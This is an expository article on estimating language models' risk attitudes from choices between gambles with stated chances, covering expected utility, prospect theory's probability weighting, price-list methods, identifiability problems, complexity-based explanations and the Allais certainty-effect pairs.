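# Probability weighting and risk attitudes in language models' choices between gambles with stated chances

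## Lotteries, utility and decision weights

People increasingly use language models to advise on decisions or to make them. To study how the models handle risk, researchers use a method from experimental economics. They describe a gamble in the prompt, with its payoffs and chances, and record which option the model picks. From many such choices they estimate the model's risk attitude, which is its tendency to give up money for safety or safety for a chance at more money. The estimates rest on expected utility theory and prospect theory, which economists and psychologists developed for people.

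A prompt might offer a choice between a sure $45 and a 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. The risky option is a lottery, a list of payoffs with stated chances that add up to one. Its expected value is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its chance: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. A risk-neutral agent compares only expected values, so it takes the lottery. Economists call an agent that takes the $45 risk averse, because it gives up $5 of expected value for certainty.

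A single answer shows the direction of the agent's risk attitude but not its strength. To measure the strength, a researcher varies the sure amount until the agent values both options equally. That amount is the lottery's certainty equivalent. If it is $45, the risk premium (expected value minus certainty equivalent) is $5, or 10% of the expected value. For money gambles, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reverses the subtraction, so a negative premium means risk aversion.

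### Expected utility

Expected utility theory replaces each amount of money with a utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as a rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Economists have used the theory both to advise people on how they should choose and to describe how they do.

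John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its standard form for stated chances in the 1940s. They began with preferences between lotteries and set four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences never run in a circle. If it ranks one lottery above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. And if it prefers lottery A to lottery B, it also prefers a mixture of A with any lottery C to the same mixture of B with C, a condition known as independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four chooses as if it were maximizing

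EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are payoffs, the p's are their chances and u is the agent's utility function. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and its unit.

The formula uses the chances as stated, so an agent's risk attitude depends entirely on the shape of u. Suppose u is the square root of the dollar amount, a curve that flattens as money grows. The first $50 then adds about 7.1 units of utility and the second $50 only about 2.9. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, while the sure $45 has a utility of √45 ≈ 6.7, so the agent takes the $45. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so the lottery's certainty equivalent is $25 and its risk premium is half its expected value. Any concave (flattening) curve produces risk aversion, a straight line produces risk neutrality, and a curve that steepens produces risk seeking.

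Studies of language models often use the power form u(x) = x^σ, which is the square root when σ = 0.5. In the $45 prompt, the agent takes the sure money if σ is below about 0.87 and the lottery if it is above. A fairly slight curve in the utility function is therefore enough to explain choosing the sure money.

### Prospect theory

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) criticized expected utility as a description of how people choose and proposed an alternative. The formulas that researchers now fit to language models mostly come from their revision of that theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992).

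The theory first replaces utility over total wealth with a value function over gains and losses from a reference point, usually what people have now. The function is v(x) = x^σ for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses. With σ below 1, it is concave for gains and convex for losses, so each further dollar matters less in either direction. The multiplier λ represents loss aversion, the extra weight of a loss over an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median σ of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25 for 25 graduate students. In the raw answers, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100.

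The other change concerns the chances. Each outcome's value is multiplied by a decision weight, which a weighting function w computes from the stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ equals 1, the formula returns p unchanged. The students' median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ at 0.61, the formula turns a 1% chance into a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance into 0.421 and a 99% chance into 0.912. The 1% chance counts for more than five times its stated size, while the other two count for less than theirs.

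These weights change fastest near 0% and 100%. Moving from 99% to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight, while moving from 10% to 11% adds about 0.009. In the theory, the first increase explains the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure outcome, which the economist Maurice Allais made famous with a pair of choices. The figures for 1% and 99% call for some caution, because Tversky and Kahneman considered their formula a good approximation between 5% and 95% and warned that people may greatly overweight very small chances or neglect them altogether.

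A decision weight also differs from a credence, the degree of belief that an outcome will occur. Someone can be certain that a coin is fair and still give the winning side a weight of 0.421 when valuing the bet.

When a lottery has several payoffs, applying w to each chance separately can produce weights that don't add up to one, and such weights can lead an agent to prefer a lottery that is worse in every respect. For example, a 10% chance of $100, a 40% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of nothing get weights of 0.186, 0.370 and 0.421, which add up to 0.977. Rank-dependent theories, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, avoid this problem by ranking the payoffs first. The weight of a payoff is then w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more). The $100 still gets 0.186, the $50 gets w(0.5) − w(0.1) = 0.234, and the zero gets the remaining 0.579.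 Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, does the same for gains and losses separately, starting with the largest loss when it weights losses. When a lottery has one prize and otherwise pays nothing, as in the $45 prompt, ranking makes no difference and the prize gets w(p).

Together, curved value and bent weights predict what psychologists call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. Tversky and Kahneman compared each student's certainty equivalents with the expected values and found this distribution:

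| | Chance of 10% or less | Chance of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% risk seeking | 88% risk averse |
| Losses | 80% risk averse | 87% risk seeking |

All four tendencies appeared together in 22 of the 25 students. A 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5, yet its median certainty equivalent was $14. The fitted formula gives only about $10, so the one-parameter curve is approximate even for the people whose choices it was fitted to. Under the same theory with the median parameters, a 5% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $8, which makes insurance attractive even when it costs more than the expected loss of $5. If the $45 prompt is restated in losses, the theory predicts that a person will choose an even chance of losing $100 over a sure loss of $45, although the gamble loses $5 more on average.

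This switch from caution at high chances of winning to risk-seeking at low ones is useful for studying language models because concave utility alone cannot produce it. An agent with a single concave utility function over money is averse to every fair gamble, whatever its odds.

### Collecting choices from a model

The simplest method is a single choice between two options. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models three pairs of lotteries that were similar to classic ones from the human experiments but not identical, so that a model could not simply recall a published answer. They presented each pair in both orders, and in terms of gains and of losses. They also varied whether they asked for the choice alone, with one sentence of justification, or with a short piece of mathematical reasoning. This design is good for testing whether wording changes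 a choice, but three pairs give little information about the full shape of a utility or weighting curve.

A price list locates the certainty equivalent more closely by holding the lottery fixed and changing the sure amount in steps. Mikaelson and colleagues, for example, used a lottery that pays 20 tokens of game money or nothing with equal chances, against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They told the model that it was playing a choice game and asked for the letter of one option. Human subjects often see the whole list at once and mark the row at which they would switch. With a model, a researcher can put each row in a new conversation, so that the model can't take the range of the list as a hint about what the lottery is worth. In their experiments with dollar gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues printed the lottery's expected value next to the payoffs, so a risk-neutral chooser only had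 to compare two numbers. Tversky and Kahneman also showed the expected value to their students.

Some price lists ask for a choice between two lotteries instead of between a lottery and a sure sum. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) gave several small open models a questionnaire of this kind, which Tanaka and colleagues published in 2010 to measure risk attitudes under prospect theory.

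A researcher can also ask directly for a certainty equivalent, the sure amount worth exactly as much as the lottery. This takes one question instead of a dozen, but people's stated amounts differ from those inferred from their choices. Tversky and Kahneman note that minimum selling prices are generally higher than certainty equivalents inferred from choices, and they used choices for all 56 of their main lotteries. Researchers should therefore check that a model's stated price agrees with its choices on a price list before using the stated price instead.

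Each of these methods must account for the fact that a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and the software draws a token at random with probability proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is the temperature setting. If "A" and "B" are the only possible tokens and the logit for "A" is higher by 1, the model answers "A" in 73% of runs at temperature 1 and in 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token. Ge and colleagues repeated each prompt 10 times at temperature 1 and found that 50 repeats changed little. Mikaelson and colleagues used 50 repeats at the same temperature. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the temperature also affects every token of that reasoning, and how often the model gives each answer no longer depends on one pair of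 logits.

### From values to choice rates

Expected utility and prospect theory both give each option a value, and read strictly they predict that an agent always takes the option with the higher one. Real choice rates such as 34 out of 50 need an additional rule. The usual one is logistic:

P(lottery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(lottery) − V(sure amount)])).

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) applies this rule with several definitions of V, including expected value, expected utility and prospect theory. The multiplier β is choice sensitivity. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it chooses the higher-valued option more often. In the $45 prompt, the lottery's expected value is $5 higher than the other option's. A risk-neutral agent with β = 0.1 chooses the lottery in 62% of runs, and one with β = 1 does so in more than 99%. The size of β means little without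 the scale of V, since the same agent's β would be one hundredth as large if payoffs were measured in cents instead of dollars.

In prospect theory, a lottery with a simple gain has the value V(lottery) = w(p) × x^σ, and the sure amount has the value V(sure amount) = s^σ, where x is the prize and s is the sure sum. A fitting program searches for the σ, γ and β that make the observed choices most probable, and also fits λ when the prompts include losses. The formula predicts that an agent with the human median σ and γ and a β of 0.5 takes the lottery over the $45 only about one time in ten.

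The rule also converts a price list into a certainty equivalent. Suppose a model takes the sure option in 10 of 50 runs when it pays $40 and in 40 of 50 when it pays $50. A logistic curve through those two rates crosses 50% at $45. Mikaelson and colleagues use the amount at that crossing as the certainty equivalent.

Sensitivity is easy to confuse with sampling temperature because both govern how random the answers look. The researcher sets the temperature but estimates sensitivity from the finished choices, and that estimate depends on the values in the formula. The two are related, though the relation does not always show in the results. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), which used a belief-updating task instead of lotteries, the fitted sensitivity fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*,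 varied the temperature of two models on two tasks, insurance claims and bets on urns, and found a structured effect on sensitivity in only two of the four combinations of model and task.

### Four readings of a cautious choice

Suppose a model takes the sure $45. At least four explanations fit this choice. They are hard to tell apart because one choice gives only one inequality, and each explanation has its own quantity that can be adjusted to satisfy it.

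The model's choices may reflect curved utility, in which case a second $50 would add less utility than the first and the model would treat the chance exactly as stated. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a person who turns down a small chance of a fortune because she has no use for that much money. Diminishing use is harder to interpret for a system that never spends the prize, though a model might follow the pattern in human writing or choose on behalf of a user who does spend it.

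Alternatively, the choice may show a real attitude to chance. In that case, the model values money linearly and takes the probability to be 50%, but gives the uncertain prize a weight below 0.45. Under the Tversky–Kahneman formula, any γ below about 0.68 gives a weight that low. The human median of 0.61 gives a certainty equivalent of $42 even with linear utility.

The model also might not use the stated number as a chance. It may act on a credence of 0.42 although the prompt says 50%, or respond to the word "sure" and the two dollar amounts while mostly ignoring the percentage. With a credence of 0.42 and linear utility, the certainty equivalent is again $42. Getting the model to act on the right probability would remove this caution, but not caution that comes from probability weighting, because an agent with that attitude to chance would already have the probability right and would still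 take the $45.

Finally, the answer may be noise or a default. A risk-neutral agent with the β of 0.1 from the earlier example takes the $45 in 38% of runs, so a single cautious answer is weak evidence of risk aversion. People are noisy too. When Tversky and Kahneman's students priced the same lotteries again in a later session, the two sets of prices had an average correlation of only 0.55. A default is more regular than noise, so it can be mistaken for a preference. Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options strongly influenced conversational models, those without special training in step-by-step reasoning. A model that tends to pick the first option will look cautious whenever the sure amount comes first. Mikaelson and colleagues found another default in the written reasoning of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which treated the decision maker's risk preference as missing information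 and assumed either risk aversion or risk neutrality, depending on the size of the stake.

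## What choices can and cannot reveal about utility and chance

More choices can rule out some explanations for why a model takes the sure $45, but only if the lotteries vary in the right way. Lotteries with two prizes can separate curved utility from probability weighting, but even hundreds of prices can't if every lottery has one prize and otherwise pays nothing. Telling an attitude to chance from a wrong belief about the chance is harder, because choices reveal only the weight of an outcome, and both affect that weight.

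### Lotteries with a single prize

Suppose an agent has the utility function u(x) = x^σ and weights a stated probability p by w(p) = p^γ. This weighting function is simpler than the Tversky–Kahneman formula. A γ of 1 still means no distortion, but a γ above 1 shrinks every chance and a γ below 1 enlarges every chance. A lottery that pays x with chance p, and otherwise nothing, has the value p^γ × x^σ. Its certainty equivalent c is the sure amount with the same value, so

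c^σ = p^γ × x^σ, and therefore c = x × p^(γ/σ).

The price depends on σ and γ only through the ratio γ/σ. An agent with σ = 0.5 and γ = 1 has square-root utility and treats chances as stated. An agent with σ = 1 and γ = 2 values money linearly and squares every chance. The ratio is 2 for both, so they agree on the value of every lottery of this kind. For example, both value a 50% chance of $100 at $25, a 10% chance at $1 and a 90% chance at $81.

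The Tversky–Kahneman formula is not a power of p, so fitting it to prices at several chances can give separate estimates of σ and γ. The estimates can be separated only because the researcher assumes the formula's shape. If the weighting function can take any shape, every σ fits equally well, because setting w(p) = (c/x)^σ reproduces all the prices.

Choice rates do little more to distinguish the two agents. If the square-root agent has a choice sensitivity of 1 and the chance-squaring agent has one of 0.1, their choice curves have almost the same slope around $25. Under the logistic rule, when the alternative is a sure $36, the square-root agent should take the 50% chance of $100 in 26.9% of runs and the chance-squaring agent in 25.0%. With 50 runs per prompt, the sampling error in each rate is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than this difference.

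Adding a second prize makes the two agents value a lottery differently. Suppose a lottery pays $100 or $36 with equal chances. The square-root agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, the utility of $64, so it values the lottery at $64. Under rank-dependent weighting, the chance-squaring agent gives the $100 a weight of 0.25 and the $36 the remaining 0.75, so it values the lottery at $25 + $27 = $52. Ranking the payoffs matters because an agent that squared both chances separately would value the lottery at $34, less than the worse prize.

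One price list with two-prize lotteries may still not be enough to separate utility from probability weighting. The questionnaire in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* begins with 14 choices between option K, which pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise, and option U, which pays a large prize with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise. The large prize rises from $68 to $1,700 over the list. A risk-neutral agent switches to U when the prize reaches $150. An agent with σ = 0.55 and the Tversky–Kahneman γ of 0.61 switches at the same row, because its concave utility reduces the value of the large prize but its weighting function offsets this by overweighting the 10% chance. A second list with different chances can separate the two effects. If the questions don't separate them, small changes in the answers can change both fitted parameters a lot.

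### Measuring credence with stated chances

The same problem arises when researchers use choices to measure what an agent believes. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe two older approaches. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took the value of money as given and inferred credence from bets. If someone considers $25 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins, their credence that the candidate will win is 0.25. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the chances as given and inferred utility.

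The betting method works only if utility is close to linear, so Pawitan and Lee restrict it to sums small relative to the bettor's wealth. An agent with square-root utility and a credence of 0.6 would value the $100 bet at $36, and its credence would be measured as 0.36.

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined gambles with stated chances, such as a roulette wheel, with gambles without them, such as a horse race. Researchers can use this combination to measure an agent's utilities first and then its credences. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, an agent that values a stated 50% chance of $100 at $36 must assign $36 a utility of 0.5. Researchers then offer the agent a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins, without stating a chance. If the agent also values this bet at $36, the bet's expected utility is 0.5, so the agent's credence that the candidate will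 win is 0.5.

The inference fails if the agent does not act on the stated chance. Suppose the agent values money linearly but treats "50%" as a chance of 0.36, and also has a credence of 0.36 that the candidate will win. It then values both bets at $36. A researcher who assumes the agent takes the 50% at face value concludes that its utility is curved, with a σ of about 0.68 in the power form. The researcher then applies this curve to the election bet and concludes that the agent's credence is 0.5. Both conclusions are wrong, but the researcher cannot detect the mistake from the choices, because the conclusions are consistent with them and with each other.

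The lottery over $100 and $36 would reveal the mistake about utility, because an agent with the inferred curve would value it at about $65, while the actual agent values it at 0.36 × $100 + 0.64 × $36, or about $59.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* applied a version of the credence step to language models. The models chose between two chances of winning $100, one stated as a percentage and the other as a phrase expressing uncertainty. Because the prize is the same in both gambles, the shape of the utility function does not affect the choice. The comparison finds the percentage that a model treats as equivalent to the phrase. That percentage equals the model's credence only if the model acts on percentages as stated. A model that treats both "50%" and the phrase as 0.36 will appear to understand the phrase as 50%.

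In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive utility and credence together from an agent's choices, without assuming any chances in advance. His proof requires the sure-thing principle, under which an agent's ranking of two bets does not depend on the amount they pay in cases where both pay the same. Pawitan and Lee note that, when the chances are known, this principle is equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Agents that weight probabilities nonlinearly violate the principle, so Savage's result does not cover them, and they are the agents for whom this problem arises.

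### Misperception or attitude

Suppose an agent's choices involving two-prize lotteries show that its utility is linear and that it gives a 50% chance of the better prize a weight of 0.25. The agent may be misjudging the chance, or it may judge the chance correctly and care more about the bad outcome than expected utility theory allows.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that caring more about the bad outcome can be rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a lottery that pays x with chance p and a smaller amount y otherwise has the value

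REU = u(y) + r(p) × [u(x) − u(y)].

The agent is sure to get at least y, and the risk function r determines how much the chance of something better adds. With linear utility and r(p) = p², a fair coin flip between $100 and $36 is worth $36 + 0.25 × $64 = $52. The arithmetic is the same as in rank-dependent weighting, but here p is the agent's actual credence. The agent knows the coin is fair but gives extra weight to the outcome if it loses. Critics object that such an agent violates independence and may therefore want to abandon its plan partway through. Defenders answer that it can foresee this and plan for it.

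Kahneman and Tversky did not defend probability weighting in this way. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, quotes their 1979 statement that prospect theory's departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". The theory can describe behavior accurately whether that behavior is sensible or mistaken.

Choices over lotteries cannot settle which interpretation is right. Write the agent's credence after reading a stated chance p as c(p), and its attitude to that credence as r. The weight in its choices is then w(p) = r(c(p)). Many pairs of c and r produce the same w:

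| | Credence after reading "50%" | Attitude to a credence q | Weight of the better prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception only, c(p) = p² | 0.25 | r(q) = q | 0.25 |
| Attitude only, c(p) = p | 0.50 | r(q) = q² | 0.25 |
| Some of each, c(p) = p^1.5 | 0.35 | r(q) = q^(4/3) | 0.25 |

In every row, w(p) = p² for every chance p, so the three agents make the same choice between any two such lotteries. For other weighting functions w too, any increasing function c with c(0) = 0 and c(1) = 1 can be paired with an r that produces w.

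Adding bets on events does not help by itself. When an agent is indifferent between a bet on a candidate and a stated chance p of the same prize, its credence in the candidate equals c(p), which is still unknown.

Further assumptions about belief can help separate an agent's credences from its attitude to risk. If its credences in heads and tails add up to one and stay the same whichever side it bets on, then being equally willing to bet on either side implies that each credence is 0.5. A weight of 0.25 must then come from its attitude to risk. The credences must stay the same because an agent that expects to lose whichever side it picks would also be equally willing to bet on either. A researcher could ask a language model directly what the chance is, but a model that answers "50%" may only be repeating the prompt. Showing that it uses 0.5 when it chooses requires evidence other than the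 choices themselves.

### Separating utility from weights

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's tradeoff method, published in 1996, measures utility without knowing the probability weights. It compares two lotteries with the same chances and is designed so that the unknown weights cancel.

For example, suppose a lottery pays $16 or $4 with equal chances. The researcher replaces the $4 with $1 and asks how large the better prize must become to make up for the loss. Both agents from the earlier example answer $25. The researcher then repeats the question with a lottery that pays $25 or $4 with equal chances, again replacing the $4 with $1. The square-root agent answers $36, and the chance-squaring agent answers $34.

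In both questions, the increase in the better prize compensates for the same loss at the same chances. The step from $16 to the first answer must therefore add as much utility as the step from the first answer to the second. The chance-squaring agent's steps are both $9, so its utility is linear. The square-root agent's steps are $9 and $11, so each extra dollar is worth less to it as the prize grows. This inference holds whatever weight the agent gives to "50%", as long as the weight is the same in both questions. Once we know the agent's utility, we can work out the weights from ordinary certainty equivalents.

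Each question in this method uses the previous answer, so an error in one step carries over to the next. In the example, a $2 difference separates a curved from a straight utility function, so testing a model whose answers vary between runs would require many repetitions or larger steps.

A probability triangle shows lotteries that have the same three possible payoffs but different chances of each. Suppose the payoffs are $0, $36 and $100. Each lottery is a point in the triangle, with the chance of $0 on the horizontal axis and the chance of $100 on the vertical axis. The remaining probability is the chance of $36. An indifference curve connects lotteries that the agent values equally.

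Under expected utility, these curves are straight and parallel. The square-root agent, for example, assigns $36 a utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one percentage point of probability moves from $36 to $0, a further 1.5 points must move from $36 to $100 to compensate the agent, wherever it starts in the triangle. For an agent with linear utility and no weighting, the figure is 0.56 points everywhere. Curvature in the utility function changes the slope of the lines but leaves them straight.

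Nonlinear weighting bends the indifference lines. When the chance of $0 rises one percentage point from 10%, the chance-squaring agent needs the chance of $100 to rise by about 4.2 points if it starts at 10%, but only about 0.63 points if it starts at 80%. The triangle can therefore reveal nonlinear weighting without any assumption about the shape of utility, but it can't show whether the weighting comes from belief or from attitude.

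*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct over such a triangle. The map did not resemble what either expected utility or cumulative prospect theory predicts. The prospect-theory prediction used only one pair of parameters, a value curvature of 0.88 and a γ of 0.52, so the mismatch is stronger evidence against those values than against probability weighting in general.

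### Safe choices on the Holt–Laury list

The price list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002 is the most popular in experimental economics, but it does not measure the curvature of utility well. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) uses a version in which a safe lottery pays $21 or $16 and a risky one pays $38.50 or $1. The chance of the better prize is the same in both lotteries and rises from 10% to 100% over ten rows. A risk-neutral person chooses the safe lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the risky one. Researchers usually treat a larger number of safe choices as a sign of more concave utility.

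Estimating curvature from the number of safe choices requires an assumption about the form of the utility function, in this case that it is a power function. Under that assumption, six safe choices imply a σ between 0.36 and 0.63. But other utility functions also lead to six safe choices. Suppose an agent sees $16 and $21 as almost equally good, with utilities of 0.65 and 0.66 on a scale where $1 is 0 and $38.50 is 1. It also makes six safe choices, but it would give up a sure $21 for a 50-50 gamble between $16 and $38.50. Its utility curve is not concave, because it is steep at the bottom, nearly flat in the middle and steeper again at the top.

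Goeree and García-Pola tested concavity directly, with lotteries that have the same expected value but different spreads. An agent with concave utility never prefers the more spread-out lottery. One baseline lottery paid $1 with a 21% chance, $16 with a 16% chance and $21 with a 63% chance. One alternative moved all the probability of $16 to $1 and $21, and the other moved all the probability of $21 to $16 and $38.50. Both alternatives are more spread out, so an agent with concave utility should choose the baseline each time. They repeated the test with five other baselines, because under expected utility the pattern of choices should not depend on the baseline's chances.

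Of the 72 subjects, 69.4% made at least five safe choices on the Holt–Laury list and would usually count as risk averse. But subjects chose the baseline both times in only 29.6% of cases, compared with 25% for random choice. The figure was 29.7% among those with at least five safe choices, so the number of safe choices did not predict concavity. Expected utility requires the same pattern for all six baselines, and only two subjects met that requirement.

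Some of these inconsistencies may be noise. The lotteries in each pair were close in value. For example, a person with square-root utility would value the baseline above at $13.97 and the first alternative at $13.59. A small error could reverse that choice, so 29.6% probably understates how many subjects had concave utility. The argument about the price list does not depend on this figure, because any number of safe choices is compatible with non-concave utility. Likewise, if a language model makes six safe choices, a σ of about 0.5 is only one possible explanation.

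### Complexity as another explanation

An agent may also avoid a lottery because it is hard to evaluate. Economists have begun to model this aversion separately from utility and probability weighting, which adds another possible explanation for the same prices.

Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, measures a lottery's complexity by how poorly the best single sure outcome approximates it. For money, one natural measure is the average distance between the payoffs and the sure amount that comes closest to them. An even chance of winning or losing $100 is then more complex than a lottery with 100 equally likely payoffs between −50 cents and +50 cents, even though it has only two outcomes. In this theory, an agent values a lottery at its expected utility minus k times its complexity, where k measures how much the agent dislikes complexity.

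An agent with linear utility, no probability weighting and a k of 0.5 values a 50% chance of $100 at $50 − $25 = $25, because the lottery has a complexity of $50. This is the same price as the two agents above give. The agent values the lottery over $100 and $36 at $68 − $16 = $52, just as the chance-squaring agent does, and the two agree on every lottery with two equally likely prizes. They differ at other chances. The complexity-averse agent values a 10% chance of $100 at $5, while the chance-squaring agent values it at $1. A dislike of complexity in this form only lowers prices, so it cannot explain why people pay more than the expected value for small chances of winning.

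*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) uses a complexity cost that depends on the probabilities of a lottery's distinct payoffs but not on their amounts. A sure payment has no such cost, which gives it an advantage even for an agent with linear utility. To detect a complexity cost, a researcher can split a 50% chance of $100 into a 25% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $99.99. Expected utility hardly changes, so a clear change in choices would suggest that the lottery's structure affects them. The researcher can cancel out the cost by comparing lotteries with the same set of probabilities, as the tradeoff method does.

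Dong and Mononen prove that their basic conditions on preferences are enough to separate utility from chance when no payoff has a probability above one half. For more likely payoffs, the two can remain inseparable unless preferences meet a further condition.

### Lotteries without the risk

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea designed an experiment that removes the risk from a lottery but keeps the arithmetic. He described each lottery as 100 boxes. In one, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. Under the "deterministic mirror" rule, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. Valuing the mirror requires the same calculation as finding the lottery's expected value, but any price other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude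 to risk.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors on price lists. Their prices for mirrors followed the fourfold pattern that people show with lotteries. On average, the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who deviated more from expected value in mirrors also deviated more in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call probability weighting comes from the difficulty of valuing a lottery. Students with more training and five times the incentives showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both tasks, and their pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

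Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalyzed the data and attributed the similarity to confusion. They found that 75% of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely priced mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent prices, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount. About 3% did so in earlier experiments.

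Simonsohn also explains how careless answers can look like probability weighting. On a price list from $0 to $25, random answers average $12.50. A 10% chance of $25 has an expected value of $2.50 and a 90% chance has one of $22.50, so random answers look like overweighting of small chances and underweighting of large ones. This error is less likely when experiments give a language model each row of the list in a separate prompt, because purely random answers then pull every choice rate toward 50% without moving the amount at which the rate crosses 50%.

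In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea responded that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the mean price of every mirror in the fourfold and loss-aversion tasks still deviated from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and errors in valuing mirrors still correlated with errors in valuing lotteries. He also argued that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell as they received feedback. Some people who answered all the questions correctly therefore still misvalued mirrors. This does not fully answer Simonsohn's objection, because a minority of careless answers can move the mean and create a correlation while leaving the median at the expected value.

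Simpler experiments, with choices between two options, have not settled the dispute. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices were nearly identical for mirrors and lotteries. Simonsohn cites one by George Wu that found large differences between them.

Wakker accepts that riskless choices can show the same pattern but disputes what Oprea infers from it. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general principles of perception and never restricted them to risk. In his view, complexity helps explain probability weighting but does not replace it. This defends prospect theory as a description, but it also makes a fitted γ harder to interpret as an attitude to chance, since a similar curve can appear in choices that involve no chance.

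Two searches of preprints for a mirror experiment on language models found none. The closest existing tests change only the wording of a lottery. For example, Mikaelson and colleagues restated a 50% chance of 20 tokens as a probability of 0.50 and as "5 in 10 times", and in another version described the sure amount as a 100% chance. Because the lottery remains risky in every version, these tests can show whether the wording affects choices but not whether the risk does.

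A mirror of the same gamble could describe ten boxes, five with 20 tokens and five empty, and pay the average of all ten. If a model values the lottery at 7 tokens and the mirror at 10, it can do the calculation, and its caution depends on whether there is risk. If it values both at 7, its caution toward the lottery may be a valuation mistake. A model that mistook the mirror for a lottery would also value both the same, so the prompt would have to make the payment rule very clear, and a researcher could check this by asking the model which payments are possible. Even a clear difference between the two values would not show whether the model misjudges the chance of winning or judges it correctly and dislikes the risk.

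## Paired choices that test for the certainty effect

Researchers can rule out curved utility as an explanation with as few as two choices, without fitting a utility function. They design the choices so that an expected-utility maximizer must take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. If the agent takes one of each, no utility function over money explains its answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of this kind as qualitative comparisons between a system's behavior and a formal set of axioms.

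### The Allais pairs

Maurice Allais presented the most famous example to economists in 1952. In one version, the agent makes these two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

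Many people take the sure $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Pawitan and Lee report that Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, who all later won Nobel prizes in economics, chose this way at the 1952 meeting.

To see why this conflicts with expected utility, give $0 a utility of 0. Taking the sure $500,000 then means that

u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000),

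which simplifies to 0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000). Taking the riskier option in the second choice means that 0.10 × u(2,500,000) > 0.11 × u(500,000). No utility function satisfies both. Economists call this a common-consequence pair because both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence condition, a shared outcome should not affect the choice.

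A common-ratio pair instead divides both chances of winning by the same number. Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, then divided both chances by four to offer a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. In the first choice, 80% of their subjects took the sure 3,000, but in the second, 65% took the chance of 4,000. The sure amount is better only if u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The 20% chance is better only if 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

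Prospect theory allows this pattern because an 80% chance gets much less weight than certainty, while chances of 20% and 25% get similar weights. With the median human γ of 0.61, the larger prize has 61% of the smaller prize's weight in the first choice and 90% in the second.

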